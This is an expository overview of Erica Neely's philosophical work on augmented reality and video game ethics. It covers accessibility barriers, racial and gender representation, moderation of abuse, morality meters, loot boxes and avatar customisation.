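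All twelve participants thought that owners should be able to augment their own property within the law, as long as the content was not deeply offensive. All twelve also thought that people should need permission to post at religious and culturally significant sites. Neely's view that owners can keep augmentations off their property received less consistent support. Participants generally rated art and social messages as acceptable in residential areas, but eight said in interviews that they would restrict content there because of harassment. Participants may have been picturing a street when they gave the ratings and somebody's own house in the interviews. They were all between 21 and 23, and ten were men, so the results are weak evidence about what the public thinks.

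Every participant expected augmented reality apps to follow the same content rules as social media. Joy and O'Hagan doubt that this would be enough, and give the example of someone covering a synagogue with pictures of money. The pictures might break no rule by themselves, but they would be hateful in that location, and a moderator who looked only at the image would miss this. Neely's day care example raises the same difficulty.

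## Video games, avatars and fiction, 2014 to 2021

In 2014, the year the machines paper came out in print, Neely published a chapter on Terry Pratchett's comic fantasy novels about the Discworld. *The Care of the Reaper Man* (Neely 2014) returns to the subject of communities, discussing how a group can function while treating its members as individuals. In several of the novels Death, a skeleton with a scythe who has grown fond of people, fights the Auditors, who make sure that the universe obeys its laws. The Auditors dislike humans for not being all the same, as the hydrogen atoms they like are. They try to replace Death with a version that has no personality, and later try to stop time.

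Neely connects Death with the ethics of care, whose proponents start from people's responsibilities to particular others and are suspicious of universal rules. While working as a farmhand, Death is horrified by a machine that cuts many stalks at once, because he thinks each stalk, like each person, should be reaped individually. Caring for particular people could lead to unjust favouritism, but Neely draws on the philosopher Virginia Held, who holds that care comes before justice because without care there would be no persons to respect. Death also follows the rules when the Auditors break them, and Neely concludes that he treats people justly because he cares about each of them.

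This works better for Death than for anyone else because he eventually meets everyone. Neely takes no position on whether ordinary humans can care for people they have never met. Game designers make decisions for millions of strangers, and Neely's work on games relies mainly on a different principle.

### Unnecessary barriers

In 2016 Neely wrote *Ethically, must game designers respond to all player requests?* for a general audience in The Conversation. She answered that designers don't have to ensure that people enjoy a game, but must put everyone in a relatively equal position to try.

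*No Player is Ideal* (Neely 2017) argues from the Kantian idea that people have intrinsic worth. Designers may hope to make money from players, but they must also respect players' own reasons for playing. They may treat players differently only if a relevant difference between the players justifies it. About half of American adults play video games, regardless of race or gender, yet Neely thinks designers often picture the ideal player as a straight white man.

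No game can suit everyone. A platform game may require fast reflexes, even though this disadvantages some people, because quick reactions are essential to the game. Neely considers a barrier unnecessary if the designer could remove it "without substantially altering the nature of the game". A racing game need not appeal to people who dislike racing, but nothing about racing requires the drivers to be male, or to have a gender at all. A designer who includes women only as sexualised sidekicks has therefore put an unnecessary barrier in front of many female players.

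One of her clearest examples is a puzzle in the adventure game Forever Lost. Players must repeat a tune on a xylophone, and the only clue is the sound of a radio elsewhere in the game, so deaf players cannot solve it without help. The rest of the game does not depend on hearing. The Conversation article points out that the xylophone's keys already had different colours, so the designer could have added a colour clue. Neely later noted that such a clue should supplement the sound rather than replace it, or the puzzle might exclude colour-blind players instead. She accepts that a game made entirely of sound might be impossible to adapt.

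### Game worlds and artistic freedom

The same test applies to a game's story and setting. In Fallout: New Vegas, players can ally with Caesar's Legion, a strict military faction that gives women no rights. The game scholar Miguel Sicart wrote that players who value order above freedom will join it. Neely replies that a woman who values order may still be unable to side with people who regard her as less than human. She does not think including the Legion was necessarily wrong, because players can choose other major factions. But she wants designers to ask why games so rarely include factions that oppress men in the same way.

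Neely is more critical of the early Elder Scrolls games. Their only dark-skinned humanoid race, the Redguards, were tough warriors with low intelligence, a racist stereotype that many players will have met in daily life. BioShock Infinite is also full of racism, since it is set in a white supremacist version of early twentieth-century America. Neely thinks designers have no duty to make players comfortable, and she finds this game ethically acceptable because the racism is central to it and players of every race have to confront it.

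Neely leaves game designers a good deal of freedom, and the duty she assigns them is moral and does not depend on any law. Designers might object that a game is a creative work and that its world is theirs to invent. Richard Bartle, writing about virtual worlds and the law, observed that many developers were deeply wary of their new accountability to outside institutions. Neely answers a designer who wants an all-white fantasy world modelled on medieval Europe by pointing out that people of colour lived there.

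That answers the appeal to history, but not a designer who simply prefers such a world. It is hard to say what the "nature" of a game is. If it is the genre, then the racism in BioShock Infinite is unnecessary too, because a shooting game does not need white supremacists. If it is whatever the designer had in mind, almost any barrier could count as necessary. Neely's examples are probably best read as requiring an exclusion to serve a purpose in the game. The racism in BioShock Infinite is meant to make players think about racism, while the Redguards' low intelligence served no such purpose in the Elder Scrolls games.

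### "Just a game", and the cost of change

Neely uses the survival game Rust to answer the objection that games are fictional and a character's appearance doesn't matter. Rust permanently assigns each player an avatar (the figure that represents the player) of random race and gender. The designer said this was partly meant to echo the claim that race and gender should not matter. Players objected, although neither feature affected how the game worked. Neely thinks white men often fail to notice the issue because most games already offer characters who look like them.

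She considers Rust's system fair if it is truly random, because everyone then has an equal chance of getting a matching avatar. However, randomness is not enough, because the lottery would also need to give each group the same odds of a match. If nine in ten avatars were white, white players would get an avatar of their own race 90% of the time, and players of any other race would do so at most 10% of the time.

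Cost is a more serious objection. Some games have budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars, and Neely observes that a designer who can lovingly create a race of cat-people can also create a few more hair textures for humans. If appearance really didn't matter and money were the only problem, studios could save just as much by making only female protagonists. She is stricter about disability. A studio that drops subtitles to pay for better scenery sacrifices something one group needs for something another group merely wants. (The scenery is not her example.)

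This argument is persuasive for large studios. A person making a game alone might have to choose between an accessible game and no game at all. Neely says little about such cases, though she allows that a lack of resources could excuse some omissions. She also excuses designers who don't know how to solve a problem. First-person shooters, for example, make some players nauseous, and for a long time nobody knew how to prevent this without spoiling the game. Designers must still try to solve such problems and keep up with research, so their obligations grow as the technology improves.

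### Other players

In multiplayer games, much of the harm comes from other players. Women and nonwhite players often face abuse in voice chat, and many leave the chat or the game as a result. Designers can fairly blame the abusers, and Neely agrees that designers cannot make everyone behave well, but they do control how players communicate and whether anyone punishes abuse.

The card game Hearthstone lets opponents send only a few stock messages, none of them offensive. That would not work in a team game, where players need to coordinate. Most designers instead provide a way to report abuse, which Neely considers a reasonable response if they punish offenders and convince players that reporting is worthwhile. Leaving targets to shame their abusers publicly would give the targets work that other players don't have to do.

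Neely thinks Riot, the company behind League of Legends, had met its duty because it kept trying new remedies, even though the game still had many abusive players. This is a forgiving standard, since a company could satisfy it with a long series of cheap measures it had little reason to think would work.

### Morality in a game for one

*The Ethics of Choice in Single-Player Video Games* (Neely 2019) considers choices that involve no other players. Neely argued in her paper on machines that moral standing depends on having interests, and fictional characters have none. Players therefore seem free to treat these characters however they like.

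Neely begins her answer with the philosopher Johnny Søraker's distinction between consequences inside a virtual world and consequences outside it. In the role-playing game Arcanum, players can blow up a bridge, and they learn at the end that the town it served declined from lack of trade. This is a harm within the game's story, just as Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty are enemies within theirs. The designers decide which actions are possible and what consequences they have, and the player chooses among those actions.

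Many games track these choices with a morality meter, which rises after good acts and falls after bad ones. Suppose one player burns down a village (−50) and then carries out six rescues (+10 each), while another carries out a single rescue. Both end on +10, because the first player's rescues offset the burning in the total. Mass Effect avoids this by counting heroic and ruthless acts separately. The first player would then have 60 good points and 50 bad ones, and the second would have 10 good points and no bad ones.

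Separate counts don't solve the other problems. Neely notes that meters rarely take account of intentions or circumstances, so a starving thief loses as many points as a greedy one. Players may also disagree with the designers' moral views. A farmer in Arcanum asks for help with wild animals ruining his crops, and the game lowers the score of any player who kills them. Neely finds this judgement questionable, since the farmer's livelihood is at stake.

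Sicart's more basic complaint is that players who know how a meter works can treat it as one more thing to manipulate, and can reload a saved game and choose again if they dislike a result. He regards this as strategy without moral reflection. Neely replies that such players are still comparing consequences and may be reflecting on the character's story as a whole, though she admits that they may not be reflecting at all. A player who reloads to get a better sword is also comparing consequences, so her reply shows only that reloading is compatible with moral thought.

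Her main example is Life is Strange, whose lead character can rewind time for short periods. A player can pick one option, see what happens, then go back and try the other. Whichever the player picks, the character often wonders aloud whether the other would have been better. The rewind stops working once she leaves an area, and many consequences appear only much later, so a choice that looked best may turn out badly. The game also saves only at certain points, so changing an old decision means replaying a large section. Partway through, the character starts to lose her power. In one scene she has to talk someone out of suicide, and the player, who is used to rewinding, knows they can't undo a mistake this time.

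Neely concludes that even a very artificial system can make people think about right and wrong. But the example also gives Sicart some support, because much of its force comes from moments when players can no longer undo what they did.

### Harm to the player

Outside the story, the only person a single-player game can directly harm is the player. World of Warcraft is a multiplayer game, but one of its quests involves no other players and has the player poke baby monkeys with a sharp stick. Neely argues that this is wrong if it makes the player less ethical in real life, for example by dulling the player's empathy. She is replying to the view that fictional acts harm no one, and she credits Matt McCormick and Mark Coeckelbergh with earlier versions of the argument. Brey (2014) likewise held that acts in virtual environments can be problematic under virtue ethics.

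On Neely's account, the same act in a game can be wrong for one player and good for another. A player who feels revulsion at poking monkeys in a game may learn something about cruelty. Neely expects less moral risk from games about wizards and dragons than from games like Grand Theft Auto IV, whose situations resemble real life, but she thinks this resemblance also makes moral benefit more likely. She worries more about habits than single acts. Playing one game in which a white hero shoots only nonwhite enemies may have no effect, but playing dozens might.

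The evidence is the weak point, since Neely acknowledges that studies of games' effects contradict one another and that players may not notice a change in themselves. She criticises Sicart for writing about a model player with the maturity to reflect, when actual players often don't. In a note she adds that these concerns also apply to designers, who can build worlds that discourage players from thinking about what they do. But she gives neither players nor designers a rule for acting under this uncertainty, though she gave one in the case of machines. Such a rule would be hard to find, because a violent game might make one player callous and another more sensitive.

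### Paying to play

Neely's next article on games, *Come for the Game, Stay for the Cash Grab* (Neely 2021), discusses free games that sell extras, including loot boxes, which contain random items. It first appeared online in November 2019. According to a summary, Tampere University's *Loot Boxes, Microtransactions and Freemium Games*, she again relies on a principle of universal rules, under which nobody may make an exception for themselves.

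Neely objects to loot boxes partly because players often don't know the odds. Suppose a box costs $3 and the only item a player wants is worth $60 to them. The box is worth buying if the chance of getting the item is above 5%, but a player who doesn't know the chance can't tell whether to buy it. Publishing the odds would fix this. It would not remove the resemblance to gambling, which Neely treats as a separate problem. She is more lenient towards collectible card games because buying random cards is an expected part of them.

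Of the extras that are not random, Neely was least concerned about cosmetic items and had mixed views on items that save time, according to Tampere University. She condemned useful items that players can get only with real money, and compared buying them to buying a fourth strike in baseball. EOLT's encyclopedia entry *loot boxes* cites her on this "pay-to-win" problem. She also objected to charging players to skip parts of a game or remove advertisements, since the designers created the inconvenience themselves. This objection seems too strict for advertisements, because a free game has to earn money somehow, and players who pay to remove them are paying for what others get by watching them.

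### "Avatars"

Neely's chapter "Avatars" appeared in the collection *Future Morality* (Edmonds 2021). It deals with virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people trade, socialise and date through their avatars (Philosophy 24/7). According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Neely argues that designers must give all users the same range of options for customising their avatars.

The duty to offer users "the same range" of choices makes more sense if it means that users should be equally able to represent themselves. If it meant only that everyone sees the same menu, a menu of only white faces would satisfy it, even though only some users could make an avatar that looked like them. Neely had already called this kind of design unethical in 2017, when she complained that many games let players darken a character's skin but not change the facial features or hair. She praised The Sims 4 for letting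 players choose a character's gender, clothing and ability to become pregnant independently, so that a transgender player could create a character like himself.

Neely did not argue that every game must offer customisation, and had no objection to games that give everyone the same fixed character or turn all players into fish-people. Artistic freedom is a weaker defence in a world like Second Life, where people conduct much of their ordinary social life. Cost still matters, because no designer can anticipate every face and body, but it is a poor excuse for offering detailed options that serve only some groups.

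The chapter's principle also complicates Neely's mild view of cosmetic purchases. If a company gave away straight hair and charged for tightly curled hair, the item would be purely cosmetic, yet some users would have to pay for an avatar that looked like them.

### Publications after 2021

The main online lists of Neely's work include no publications after 2021, but none of the lists is complete. Ohio Northern University's collection has nothing by her after 2019, so it omits both 2021 works. PhilPeople includes "Avatars" but not the loot box article or the Pratchett chapter. A computer science bibliography, *Erica L. Neely*, ends with the loot box article. It also lists a 2019 paper, "Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents", which suggests that she had not entirely left the subject of machines while writing about games.
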